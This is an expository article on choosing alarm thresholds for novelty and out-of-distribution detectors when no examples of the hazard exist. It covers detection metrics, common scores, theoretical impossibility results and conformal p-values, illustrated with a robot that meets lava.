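# Setting novelty thresholds without examples of the dangerous novelty

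## What a novelty threshold decides

A novelty detector estimates how unfamiliar an input is to an automated system and raises an alarm when the estimate passes a fixed threshold. Engineers add these detectors to image classifiers, robots and other trained systems because a system trained under one set of conditions can behave badly under others, often with no outward sign of trouble. Most research on the subject, which goes by names such as anomaly detection, novelty detection and out-of-distribution detection, concerns how to compute the estimate. The threshold gets less attention, although every alarm depends on it, and whoever sets it usually has no examples of the situation the alarm is meant to catch.

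### The robot and the lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty. An engineer, Alice, builds a robot that has to reach a target, and she expects it to cross grass lawns and dirt paths on the way. She trains a perception system to tell these terrains apart, then writes a reward function that takes the system's output and gives a number for the robot's planner to maximise. In the gridworld version, the target earns +1, a dirt cell +0.1 and a grass cell −0.2. Alice designs the reward for a map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the robot later runs on a map that is 5% lava, a terrain she never thought of.

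The reward function still returns a number for lava, but the number is arbitrary because a terrain classifier that knows only dirt, grass and target must label each lava cell as one of the three. With several lava cells on the map, there is a fair chance that at least one is labelled as target, and the planner then steers towards it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that planners that optimized the reward as written did worse in this version of the experiment than in the version where the reward was computed directly from raw sensor readings.

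Their own remedy uses no detector. The robot treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, samples many reward functions that would have led to equally good behaviour on the lava-free map, and follows the path that does best under the worst of them. Some of the sampled functions penalise lava, so the robot goes round it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that it would also go round a pot of gold.

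A novelty detector does the same job more crudely. Before the robot enters a cell, the detector scores how unfamiliar the sensor reading for that cell is and compares this novelty score with the threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the robot carries on with the reward as written. If it is above, the robot stops or asks Alice what this terrain is worth to her. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) gives halting as one response where continuing might be dangerous, after which an operator works out how to retrain the system. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key.

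The pot of gold is a problem here too, since a detector responds to unfamiliarity whether or not the situation is harmful. Below, *hazard* means only a novel situation in which acting as trained would do damage, and of which no example is available when someone sets the threshold.

### Rates, AUROC and FPR95

Normal, or in-distribution, data are inputs from the conditions the engineers trained the system for. For Alice, these are readings from dirt, grass and target cells. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, or outliers, come from any other conditions, and lava is one of very many kinds. The false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm. The detection rate is the share of inputs *of a stated novel kind* that raise an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of that kind that don't. At a given threshold, a detector therefore has one false alarm rate and a separate detection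 rate for each kind of novelty.

Suppose that Alice scores twenty ordinary cells and gets 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. She also scores twenty cells of water, a terrain absent from training. Fourteen water cells score above 20, and the other six score 6.5, 12.5, 14.5, 15.5, 16.5 and 18.5. With the threshold at 19, one ordinary cell in twenty sets off an alarm, which is a false alarm rate of 5%. Fourteen of the twenty water cells also set one off, so the detection rate for water is 70% and the miss rate is 30%. If Alice lowers the threshold to 12, she catches nineteen water cells, but eight ordinary cells, or 40%, now set off alarms too. Moving the threshold trades missed water against false alarms, but it cannot make the scores of water and ordinary cells any easier to tell apart. Even at the 5% setting, a robot that crosses twenty ordinary cells will stop needlessly once on average.

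A detector's detection rate can depend heavily on the kind of novelty, even at a fixed threshold. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested a published detector called ODIN with a classifier of small photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes of animals and vehicles. They set the threshold for 5% false alarms. At that threshold, ODIN missed 4.3% of the images from one outlier collection, 11.4% from a second and 50.9% from a third, which consists of photographed house numbers.

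Researchers who want to compare detectors often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the "receiver operating characteristic" curve. This curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. More simply, the AUROC equals the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random normal input, an interpretation used in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). Alice can form 400 pairs of one water cell and one ordinary cell. The water cell has the higher score in 361 of them, so her AUROC is 0.90. A detector that guesses gets 0.5, and one that separates the two groups completely gets 1.

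A high AUROC means only that some good threshold exists. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated detectors that all had a perfect AUROC, but one left a wide gap between normal and outlier scores and another left almost none. A good threshold for the second detector would have to fall within that very narrow gap.

The other usual figure, FPR95, does involve a threshold. It is the share of outliers that pass as normal when the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. In Alice's example that threshold is 19, and FPR95 for water is 30%.

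FPR95 is easy to misread. It stands for "false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate", and many papers call normal inputs "positive", so their false positive is an outlier that the detector took for a normal input. This convention is old, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses it. An engineer in charge of an alarm would instead assume that a false positive is a false alarm. Other researchers do call outliers positive, and their FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm when the threshold catches 95% of outliers. For Alice's water cells, the first definition gives 30% and the second gives 40%.

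Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both definitions in the benchmark literature, and some papers that give neither. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) calls the second quantity FNR@95 and notes that earlier work called it FPR@95. The false positives that Zollicoffer and colleagues report for their agents are false alarms in the ordinary sense. The AUROC is the same under either definition, because swapping the labels and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged. Below, FPR95 always means the share of outliers missed at a false alarm rate of 5%.

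### Five common scores

Papers also differ in the sign of the score, and most of the scores below originally measured familiarity. Here a higher score always means less familiar.

The oldest of these detectors in deep learning uses the maximum softmax probability. A classifier computes one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If the largest probability is low, the detector counts the input as novel. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this method as a baseline, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with the term "out-of-distribution detection". A single probability is a poor measure of confidence. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. It generally gave real digits even higher confidence,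 so the detector still separated them from the noise with an AUROC of 0.90.

The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, works on the logits before the softmax function rescales them. For logits f₁ to f_K it is

E(x) = −T · log( e^(f₁/T) + … + e^(f_K/T) ),

where T is a constant, 1 in the simplest case. Logits of (10, 2, 1) and (5, −3, −4) give identical softmax probabilities, with a maximum of 0.9995, because the second set is the first shifted down by five. Their energies are −10 and −5, so the second input counts as less familiar. Liu and colleagues show the same effect on two real images, one from the training distribution and one a house number: the softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, the energies −11.19 and −7.11. They reverse the sign before they apply a threshold, whereas *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a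 comparison of detectors on plant-disease images, keeps high energy as the mark of novelty.

Distance-based scores are computed from the classifier's internal features, the numbers the network computes just before the logits, rather than from its output. For the Mahalanobis score, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the features of each class and measure how far a new input lies from the nearest one. If f is the input's feature vector, μ the centre of a class, and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary separately and together, the squared distance is (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ), so a deviation counts for more in a direction where normal data vary little. The score would suit Alice's gridworld, where each terrain's sensor readings are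 actually Gaussian.

The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution, and the nearest-neighbour score does not. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the features of an ordinary classifier and found that the classes did not follow this distribution. Their score rescales the features to unit length and takes the distance from the new input to its k-th closest training input.

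Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the next observation from the history so far and the chosen action. The size of its prediction error can also serve as a novelty score. One version in Zollicoffer and colleagues averages, over all pixels, the difference between the frame the model expected and the frame it reconstructs after seeing the real one. They tested it in a small gridworld where lava appears only after training. Its AUROC was 0.77, close to the 0.73 and 0.76 of the two other methods they compared. At 0.77, the score ranks a normal case above a novel one in about a quarter of comparisons.

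None of these scores is best in every case. Sun and colleagues computed FPR95 for four of them on the same CIFAR-10 classifier, using five collections of outlier images: house numbers (SVHN), two sets of scenes (LSUN and iSUN), textures, and places (Places365).

| Score (FPR95, %) | SVHN | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Places365 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 59.7 | 45.2 | 54.6 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 57.7 |
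| Energy | 54.4 | 10.2 | 27.5 | 55.2 | 42.8 | 38.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 9.2 | 67.7 | 6.0 | 23.2 | 83.5 | 37.9 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 28.0 | 18.5 | 24.7 | 26.7 | 47.8 | 29.2 |

The energy and Mahalanobis scores have almost the same average but fail on different kinds of outliers. Someone who expected house numbers would pick Mahalanobis, but it would miss five in six outliers if they turned out to be photographs of places.

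### Tuning the score and setting the threshold

Turning such a formula into a working detector takes two choices, which papers often merge. Most scores have internal parameters, such as the k of the nearest-neighbour distance. *Tuning the score* means choosing these parameters so that outliers score higher than normal inputs. *Setting the threshold* means choosing how high the tuned score must be to raise an alarm. Tuning requires outliers, or substitutes for them, to compare with normal inputs, but a threshold can be set using normal data alone.

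Sun and colleagues set k and the threshold separately. They chose k from ten candidates between 1 and 5,000 using a validation procedure from earlier work, which gave 50 for a classifier with ten classes and 200 for one with a hundred. They then set the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs would pass. They describe the method as independent of out-of-distribution (OOD) data. This is true of the threshold, but whether it is true of k depends on the validation procedure.

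Lee and colleagues' results show how much tuning can matter even when the threshold rule stays the same. Their full method combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network, with a weight for each layer, and adds a small perturbation to each input. They first tuned the weights and the perturbation size on 1,000 normal images and 1,000 images from the same outlier collection they later tested on. For one classifier of a hundred object classes, the detector then caught 91.9% of house numbers at a false alarm rate of 5%. Since nobody has such outliers in practice, they also tuned on adversarial images, which are normal images with small computed changes that mislead the classifier. Detection of house numbers fell to 41.9%. The loss was slight in many of their other pairings of classifier and outliers, but no one could have told from the normal data which pairings would have a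 large loss.

*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) treats tuning as a distinct and neglected problem. Its introduction refers to parameters that control "thresholds or shaping functions", but "thresholds" is ambiguous. It could mean the level at which a detector raises an alarm, or the level at which some scores clip the network's internal activations. The paper suggests optimising AUROC and FPR95. AUROC involves no alarm level and FPR95 assumes the 95% convention, so even a perfectly tuned detector would leave open how many false alarms its owner should accept.

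A threshold set from a chosen false alarm rate assumes nothing about the anomalies, and for that reason it doesn't guarantee catching them. Zollicoffer and colleagues object to all thresholds, arguing that setting one takes at least implicit foreknowledge of the anomalies. Their objection doesn't apply to a threshold set this way, though it does apply to the one for their own pixel-difference score, which they adjusted for each environment to improve its results, using values from 0.5 to 7.

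Outliers, when available, can also help set the threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues set ODIN's threshold using another image collection that looked similar to the training data. The false alarm rate rose from 5% to 19.6%, and the share of missed house numbers fell from 50.9% to 17.0%. Whether this was an improvement depends on how harmful a needless stop is and on how closely future outliers resemble those used to set the threshold.

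Alice has no such collection for lava. She can record as many dirt, grass and target cells as she likes and keep several thousand out of training as a calibration set, normal data used only to set the threshold. She can then choose a threshold at which one normal cell in twenty triggers the alarm, or one in a thousand, and check the rate on fresh normal cells. She cannot measure the detection rate for lava this way. Any other terrain she brings in, like the water above, is a proxy outlier, an available example used in place of the missing hazard.

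## Why normal data cannot give a detection rate

A detection rate depends on how normal inputs score and on how the hazard scores, and Alice's calibration set contains only normal inputs. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, give the relation in one line. Let F₀(t) be the share of normal inputs that score t or less, and Fₐ(t) the share of hazard inputs that do. If a threshold is to let through a share q of normal inputs, it has to be the score at which F₀ reaches q, written F₀⁻¹(q). Hazard inputs that score higher raise the alarm, so

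detection rate = 1 − Fₐ(F₀⁻¹(q)).

For Alice's water cells and q = 95%, F₀⁻¹(q) is 19 and Fₐ(19) is 0.30, which gives the 70% counted earlier.

Normal data supply F₀ and therefore the threshold, but they carry no information about Fₐ. For example, Ye and colleagues compute the threshold from the scores of normal inputs alone, but they need a set of labelled anomalies to compute the detection rate.

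### Three hazards and one threshold

Suppose scores on normal data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a false alarm rate of 1%. Suppose also that the scores of three possible hazards follow bell curves of the same width, with means of 4, 1 and −1.

| Mean score of the hazard | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
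| 4 | 95% | 99% | 0.998 |
| 1 | 9% | 26% | 0.76 |
| −1 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 0.24 |

For the hazard with mean 4, the threshold is 1.67 standard deviations below the average hazard score, so on a bell curve 95% of the hazard's scores are above it. For the hazard with mean 1, the threshold is 1.33 standard deviations above the average, so only 9% are. The hazard with mean −1 has a lower average novelty score than normal inputs, so the robot would stop for it less often than for an ordinary lawn. A detector can therefore do worse on a hazard than an alarm that goes off at random 1% of the time.

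The calibration set would be the same in all three cases, and a larger one would only estimate the threshold of 2.33 more precisely. The detection rate also depends on the spread of the hazard's scores. A hazard with mean 1 and a standard deviation of 3 would set off the alarm 33% of the time instead of 9%. Normal data cannot even show which of two scores is better, because comparing their detection rates requires a value of Fₐ for each.

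*DSDE* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on combining several detectors, describes detection without outlier samples as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the input comes from the training distribution, and the alternative is that it comes from some other distribution Q. Q can be any other distribution, including those of the three hazards in the table, so the test has no single detection rate.

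### Treating rare inputs as suspect

A designer who knows nothing about the hazard can still expect it to look unlike normal data, and so raise the alarm wherever normal data are rare. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) formalize this idea in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*. They measure the density h of the normal data relative to a known reference distribution µ over all possible inputs, and count an input x as anomalous if h(x) is no higher than a chosen level ρ.

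Such a rule accepts the smallest region that contains a given share of normal data, which is why people also call it minimum-volume detection. Let A be the region where h is above ρ, suppose it contains 95% of normal data, and let B be any other region that contains 95%. The part of A outside B then holds as much normal data as the part of B outside A. Normal data are denser everywhere in A than outside it, so the part of A outside B has less volume, as measured by µ. A is therefore no larger than B.

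If hazards are distributed according to µ, a detector with a small accepted region will miss few of them, and Alice can calculate its detection rate. Suppose her sensor gives readings from 0 to 100, and 99% of normal readings lie between 20 and 40. A detector that accepts only this band will catch 80% of hazards if their readings are spread evenly over the scale, but it will catch no lava if lava always reads 30.

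Steinwart and colleagues acknowledge that µ and ρ together define what an anomaly is, and that a user has to make some assumption about anomalies before any data can help. They add that many popular algorithms, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly assume that µ is uniform. Someone who uses one of these chooses ρ but may never notice that µ was also a choice.

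They also prove that finding the region A is the same problem as training an ordinary classifier to tell normal data from artificial points sampled from µ. With the right weights, the best such classifier draws its boundary exactly where h equals ρ. Its error is

(1/(1 + ρ)) × false alarm rate + (ρ/(1 + ρ)) × share of artificial points accepted.

This gives engineers a way to compare detectors on test data, which Steinwart and colleagues say the field lacked. The second term is the miss rate for artificial hazards drawn from µ, so it applies to lava only as far as lava resembles a random draw from µ.

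### Perfect knowledge of the normal data

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect density estimate would not solve the problem. They start from the observation that the same objects can have several equally complete descriptions, and that the density changes from one description to another.

Suppose a warehouse robot handles cubic crates with sides of up to one metre, and longer sides are more common, with a probability density of 2x at side length x. A detector that uses this exact density to flag the lowest-density crates, with a 5% false alarm rate, will flag those with sides under 22 cm. If each crate is instead recorded by its volume, x³, the new density is the old one divided by 3x², the rate at which volume grows with side length. The result, 2/(3x), is lowest for the largest crates, so a detector that uses this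 density with the same false alarm rate will flag crates with sides over 97 cm. The two detectors flag opposite ends of the range even though side length and volume contain the same information about a crate.

Le Lan and Dinh propose as a principle that, given unlimited data and model capacity, a detector's verdict should not depend on which of two equivalent descriptions it receives. They show that density-based detectors violate it about as badly as possible:

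- One can re-describe almost any distribution so that it becomes uniform. In one dimension it is enough to replace each reading by its percentile. Every input then has the same density, and the detector has nothing to go on.
- One can also choose the ranking in advance. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is a re-description under which the density of each input equals that score. The proof changes only one coordinate of the input.
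- With two or more dimensions, one can swap the densities of any two chosen inputs while the distribution as a whole stays exactly the same. Training a network to turn its inputs into a standard bell curve therefore does not fix the ranking either.

The last two results assume that the normal data have a positive density everywhere in a region without holes or dents. They also cover the variant of the method that flags inputs with unusually high or low density, instead of only low density.

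Le Lan and Dinh answer the objection that nobody sets out to describe inputs perversely by pointing out that nobody chose the usual descriptions with anomaly detection in mind either. A photograph's pixel values depend on how manufacturers tuned the sensor and how software later shrank the image. Le Lan and Dinh also give an example in ordinary colour values. Almost all the pixels in an image are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a certain dark grey. The black pixels are spread over a region of colour space a thousand times larger than the white ones, so both have a density of about 0.001. The grey has a tenth of that density, so a detector with a perfect density model would flag only the grey pixels, though a person would pick out the white ones as odd.

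A stronger objection is that an input that normal conditions could never produce has zero density under every description. A crate with three-metre sides, for example, would be an anomaly whether measured by length or by volume. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight random noise to the pixels of two image collections would make each able, in principle, to produce images from the other, and that people generally don't know whether anomalies lie outside the range of normal data. Their argument applies when a hazard produces inputs that normal conditions could also produce, if only rarely.

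One remedy is to divide the density of the normal data by that of a second, "background" distribution. Re-describing the inputs changes both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But someone has to choose the background, which plays the same part as µ, and Le Lan and Dinh call this choice an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. For the crates, a background uniform in side length gives the detector that flags small crates, and one uniform in volume gives the detector that flags large ones.

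### What an algorithm can learn

These arguments concern density, and a better method might not rely on it. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, therefore considered every possible algorithm. They used the framework of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, the standard theory of when a finite sample is enough to learn from. Each problem is a pair of distributions, one for normal inputs and one for outliers. The algorithm sees samples of only the normal inputs and must produce a rule that separates the two. Detection is learnable over a collection of such pairs if a single algorithm's error approaches the best achievable error as the sample grows, at a rate that holds for every pair in the collection.

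If the collection contains all possible pairs, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where the available rules all agree on what is an outlier. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the same work, traces this to overlap between normal inputs and outliers. Suppose a tenth of dirt cells and every lava cell give a reading of 50. An alarm at 50 needlessly stops the robot on a tenth of the dirt, but without that alarm the robot can enter all the lava. If both errors are equally bad, the alarm is better only when more than one cell in eleven is lava. The normal data don't show how common lava will be, so two maps with identical training data can need opposite rules.

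Ruling out overlap does not make detection learnable in general. Fang and colleagues show that learning still fails over the collection of all non-overlapping pairs if the detection rules come from a family of limited complexity, such as those a neural network of fixed size can represent. A large enough fully connected network, with or without the softmax and energy scores, can succeed over this collection if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The extended version of their paper proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, so dropping the threshold and asking only for a good AUROC does not help. They conclude that no one should expect a detection algorithm that works universally.

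Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that detection over all non-overlapping pairs remains impossible even if the algorithm can use any rule and collect as much data as needed before it stops, so limited complexity was not the real obstacle. Any finite sample of normal readings is compatible with infinitely many pairs, so the algorithm cannot determine which pair produced the sample. If it accepts readings it has not seen, some of them may belong to the hazard, and if it rejects them all, it also rejects most future normal readings.

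They also show that if a share α of inputs are outliers, no algorithm can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) on every non-overlapping pair of normal and outlier distributions. When α is 10%, this bound is 9%, while a detector that never raises an alarm has an error of 10%.

### Restrictions that are enough

Real hazards are not arbitrary, however, and Garov and Chaudhuri mainly wanted to find out how much one has to assume about hazards. They describe a cautious algorithm that accepts an input only if no hazard consistent with the assumptions and the training data could have produced it. This algorithm or a variant of it works under several assumptions, all of which include the condition that normal inputs and hazards do not overlap.

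| Further assumption | Accept an input if | Can one fix the sample size in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| A gap wider than a known distance τ separates hazards from normal inputs | it lies within τ of a training input | Yes, if the normal inputs fit in a region of known size |
| The hazard's density cannot change faster than a known limit | it lies within a small distance of a training input | Yes, on the same condition |
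| The normal density cannot change faster than a known limit | the estimated normal density there is high enough | Yes, on the same condition |
| Normal inputs fill a region without holes or dents and have a density | it lies between training inputs | No |

If there is a gap, Alice can measure the distance from each new reading to the nearest training reading and raise the alarm when it exceeds τ. This is a nearest-neighbour detector whose threshold comes from the assumption about lava instead of a chosen false alarm rate. If the assumption is true, the detector catches all lava. Alice can measure the false alarm rate on fresh normal cells and lower it by recording more of them. Fang and colleagues reach the compatible result that the nearest-neighbour method of Sun and colleagues approaches the best possible error when there is such a gap and the space of inputs is bounded and closed.

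A limit on how fast the hazard's density can change bounds the share of the hazard missed, even without a fixed gap between normal and hazardous readings. Suppose that readings are single numbers, that normal and hazardous readings do not overlap, and that the hazard's density can rise by at most 1 for each unit of distance. The hazard's density is zero at a normal training reading and at most r at a distance r from it, so at most r² of the hazard's readings lie within r on either side. If Alice has 1,000 training readings and accepts anything within 0.001 of one of them, she misses at most 1,000 × 0.001², or 0.1%, of the hazard. The bound depends on the assumed limit, which she cannot check because she has never seen the hazard.

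Fang and colleagues have a similar positive result, which requires a half-and-half mixture of normal inputs and outliers to have a density between two fixed bounds relative to a reference measure µ. The upper bound keeps a hazard from concentrating in a tiny region of the input space, as lava would if it always read exactly 30. This is a weaker form of Steinwart and colleagues' assumption, since the hazard no longer has to follow µ but must not be too concentrated relative to it.

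Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well in practice because real data and the usual benchmarks happen to have convenient properties of this sort. That is plausible, though they leave the question to later work. Fang and colleagues point out that many benchmarks pair collections that differ in both subject and style, such as handwritten digits and photographs of objects, where a gap is plausible. They consider it an open question how to develop a theory for collections that resemble each other. The smoothness assumptions provide part of such a theory, but only if someone can justify the numerical limit.

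Alice cannot verify any of these assumptions with her calibration set. Some concern only the shape of the normal data, but the assumption that normal and hazardous readings don't overlap concerns the hazard. Strictly speaking, it is false in her gridworld, because a Gaussian distribution gives every possible reading some probability, so dirt could in principle produce any reading that lava does. The gap between normal and hazardous data must also exist in the numbers used to compute the score. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on normal classes may never have learned the features that would show it.

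Every claim about detection therefore needs a condition. With the bell curves used earlier and 1% false alarms, Alice can say that the detector catches at least 90% of lava if lava's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of at least 3.6. Others can then dispute whether the mean is that high.

Evidence for such a condition does not have to come from examples of the hazard. Suppose that grass and dirt never get hotter than 70 °C, and that nothing below 200 °C can damage the robot by heat. An alarm set at 100 °C, with an accurate thermometer, will then catch every heat hazard, including lava, even though Alice has no reading from lava and never thought of it. The alarm will not catch other kinds of hazard, such as a pond.

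## Setting the threshold from normal data alone

Alice seldom knows a physical limit that covers the hazards she worries about, but she can always measure how normal inputs score. She chooses a false alarm budget, the share of normal inputs on which she will accept an alarm, and sets the threshold at the score that this share of her calibration inputs exceeds. With 2,000 calibration cells and a budget of 1%, 20 cells score above the threshold, which is the 99% quantile of the scores.

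The calibration set has to stay out of training because a model usually fits the inputs it trained on more closely than new ones. Training inputs therefore tend to have lower novelty scores, and a threshold set from them would be too low. The nearest-neighbour score is an extreme case, because the nearest training input to any training input is that input itself, at distance zero. Alice's threshold would then be zero, and nearly every new cell would set off the alarm.

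### Where the budget comes from

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that researchers who report detection results at a fixed threshold typically choose a true positive rate of 95%, and sometimes 80%. At 95%, the budget is 5%, so 95% of normal inputs pass. In *RAINPROOF* (2022), a paper on detectors for translation systems and chatbots, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo set the threshold so that at least 80% of normal inputs pass. They had no outliers to calibrate with, and argue that even carefully built datasets may contain a significant share of outliers.

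This argument has some merit. Suppose that 2% of Alice's calibration cells show terrain she failed to recognise, and that these cells have the highest scores. A budget of 1% then puts the threshold in the middle of their scores, so half of such cells will pass. A larger budget protects against this, but the argument does not justify 20% in particular, and a 20% budget means that one ordinary request in five sets off the alarm.

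The 95% and 80% figures are conventions, useful mainly because they make papers comparable, and neither comes from an analysis of any hazard. A better starting point is how many false alarms the operator can handle. If the robot crosses 2,000 cells a day and Alice can deal with four false alarms, she can accept a false alarm rate of 0.2%. A rate of 5% would stop the robot a hundred times a day. Ideally she would also consider how many misses each extra false alarm prevents, but that requires knowing what novelty scores the hazard would get. Zollicoffer and colleagues instead use a bound from a world model, which they say needs no threshold.

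A threshold set from normal data stays the same whatever novelty turns up later. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that benchmarks often test a detector against each outlier collection separately, and the threshold can change from one collection to the next. An engineer who deploys the detector has to pick one threshold in advance. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend that benchmarks do the same, using either normal data or outliers excluded from the final test.

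### Conformal p-values

With a small calibration set, the plain quantile rule can produce more false alarms than intended. In the earlier example, Alice's twenty ordinary cells had scores from 1 to 20, and she set the threshold at 19, which one of the twenty exceeded. A new ordinary cell's score is equally likely to take any rank among the 21 scores. It exceeds 19 if it ranks highest or second highest, so the expected false alarm rate on new cells is 2/21, or about 9.5%, instead of 5%.

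The conformal p-value corrects for this. For a new input x and n calibration scores, it is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the score of x) / (n + 1).

The alarm goes off when p(x) is at most the budget α. With twenty calibration cells and a budget of 5%, a new cell sets off the alarm only if it scores above all twenty, which gives it a p-value of 1/21, or 4.8%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula, but its scores measure familiarity, so it counts the calibration scores that are at least as low as the new one.

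If x is normal, the probability that p(x) is at most α is at most α. This follows from the ranking argument alone, so it holds for any number of calibration inputs, any distribution of normal data and any score, good or bad. For example, *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) applies this guarantee to classifiers trained on generated outliers.

The added ones in the formula matter most when the budget is small. Geng and colleagues leave them out and estimate the p-value as the share of normal scores at least as extreme as the input's. An input that scores above the whole calibration set then has a p-value of zero and raises the alarm even if the budget is one in a million. With twenty calibration cells, one normal cell in 21 would raise a false alarm this way.

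The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the n + 1 inputs must be equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If Alice calibrates in dry weather and the robot then works in the rain, the inputs are not exchangeable. Wet grass may score higher than any dry cell, so the false alarm rate can rise to any level. Alice can notice this failure because the robot keeps stopping on grass.

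A detector can stay within its false alarm budget even if most of its alarms are false. If one cell in 10,000 is lava and the detector catches all of it, a false alarm rate of 1% produces about a hundred false alarms for each real one. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false. Bates and colleagues show that a reviewer can control this rate when checking many inputs together, as a bank might with a day's transactions. The reviewer sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k inputs. This method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, keeps the false discovery rate at or below α on average over calibration sets.

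It can also require a lot of calibration data. To flag a single outlier among 1,000 inputs with α at 10%, the reviewer needs a p-value of 0.0001 or less, which is impossible with fewer than 9,999 calibration inputs. The method doesn't suit Alice's robot either, because the robot has to decide about each cell before it moves.

### The luck of one calibration set

The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets that Alice might have collected. She has only one, and Bates and colleagues point out that this average may not satisfy her. If her calibration cells happened to score low, her own false alarm rate could be well above the budget.

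Bates and colleagues use an exact result from earlier work to describe how far off the true false alarm rate could be. If the scores are continuous and ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down, the rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ. Its mean is ℓ/(n + 1), and its standard deviation divided by its mean is roughly 1/√(nα). The relative precision therefore depends on nα, the number of calibration inputs Alice expects above the threshold, rather than on n alone.

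In the simplest case, with 99 calibration inputs and a false alarm budget of 1%, the threshold is the highest calibration score. The true false alarm rate is above 2% if all 99 inputs scored below the level that 2% of normal inputs exceed. The chance of this is 0.98⁹⁹, or 13.5%. The Beta distribution gives the other rows of this table, all for a budget of 1%.

| Calibration inputs | Threshold | Chance that the true false alarm rate exceeds 2% |
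|---|---|---|
| 99 | highest score | 13.5% |
| 199 | second highest | 9.1% |
| 499 | fifth highest | 2.8% |
| 999 | tenth highest | 0.5% |

A larger false-alarm budget needs fewer calibration inputs for the same relative precision. With a budget of 10% and 100 calibration inputs, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 15% is about 5.5%. With a budget of 1% and 1,600 inputs, the chance that it exceeds 1.5% is about 3%.

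Alice may want to be 90% sure that her own threshold keeps the false alarm rate within the 1% budget. If she uses the highest of 230 calibration scores, the chance that her true rate exceeds 1% is 0.99²³⁰, just under 10%. This threshold is stricter than the budget requires on average, since its expected false alarm rate is 1/231, or 0.4%. It will therefore miss some hazards that the second-highest score would have caught.

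Bates and colleagues provide a stronger guarantee. They raise each p-value so that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, Alice's calibration set keeps the false alarm rate within budget for all budgets at once. With 1,000 calibration inputs, one version of their adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value, 0.001, to 0.0046, so an alarm with a budget of 0.4% would never go off.

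The same mathematics puts an upper limit on the false alarm rate at every threshold simultaneously. Alice can therefore look at the whole curve before picking her threshold and still keep the guarantee. With a limit that holds for only one threshold, she would have to fix that threshold in advance. The proof of the simultaneous limit requires calibration inputs that are independent of one another as well as exchangeable.

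### From steps to episodes

An agent's successive states are neither independent nor exchangeable. If the robot is on grass at one step, it is probably still on grass at the next, and an odd patch of lawn can produce a run of high scores. Two hundred readings from one crossing of the lawn therefore provide much less information than two hundred readings from separate crossings.

A rate per step is also hard to interpret because it does not determine how many episodes contain a false alarm. Suppose that the robot makes each trip to the target in an episode of 200 steps, and that 1% of normal steps raise the alarm. If the steps were independent, 87% of normal episodes would contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Correlation between steps can lower this share because alarms come in clusters. The share would be 1% if the alarms filled whole episodes, and 100% if each episode had exactly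 two.

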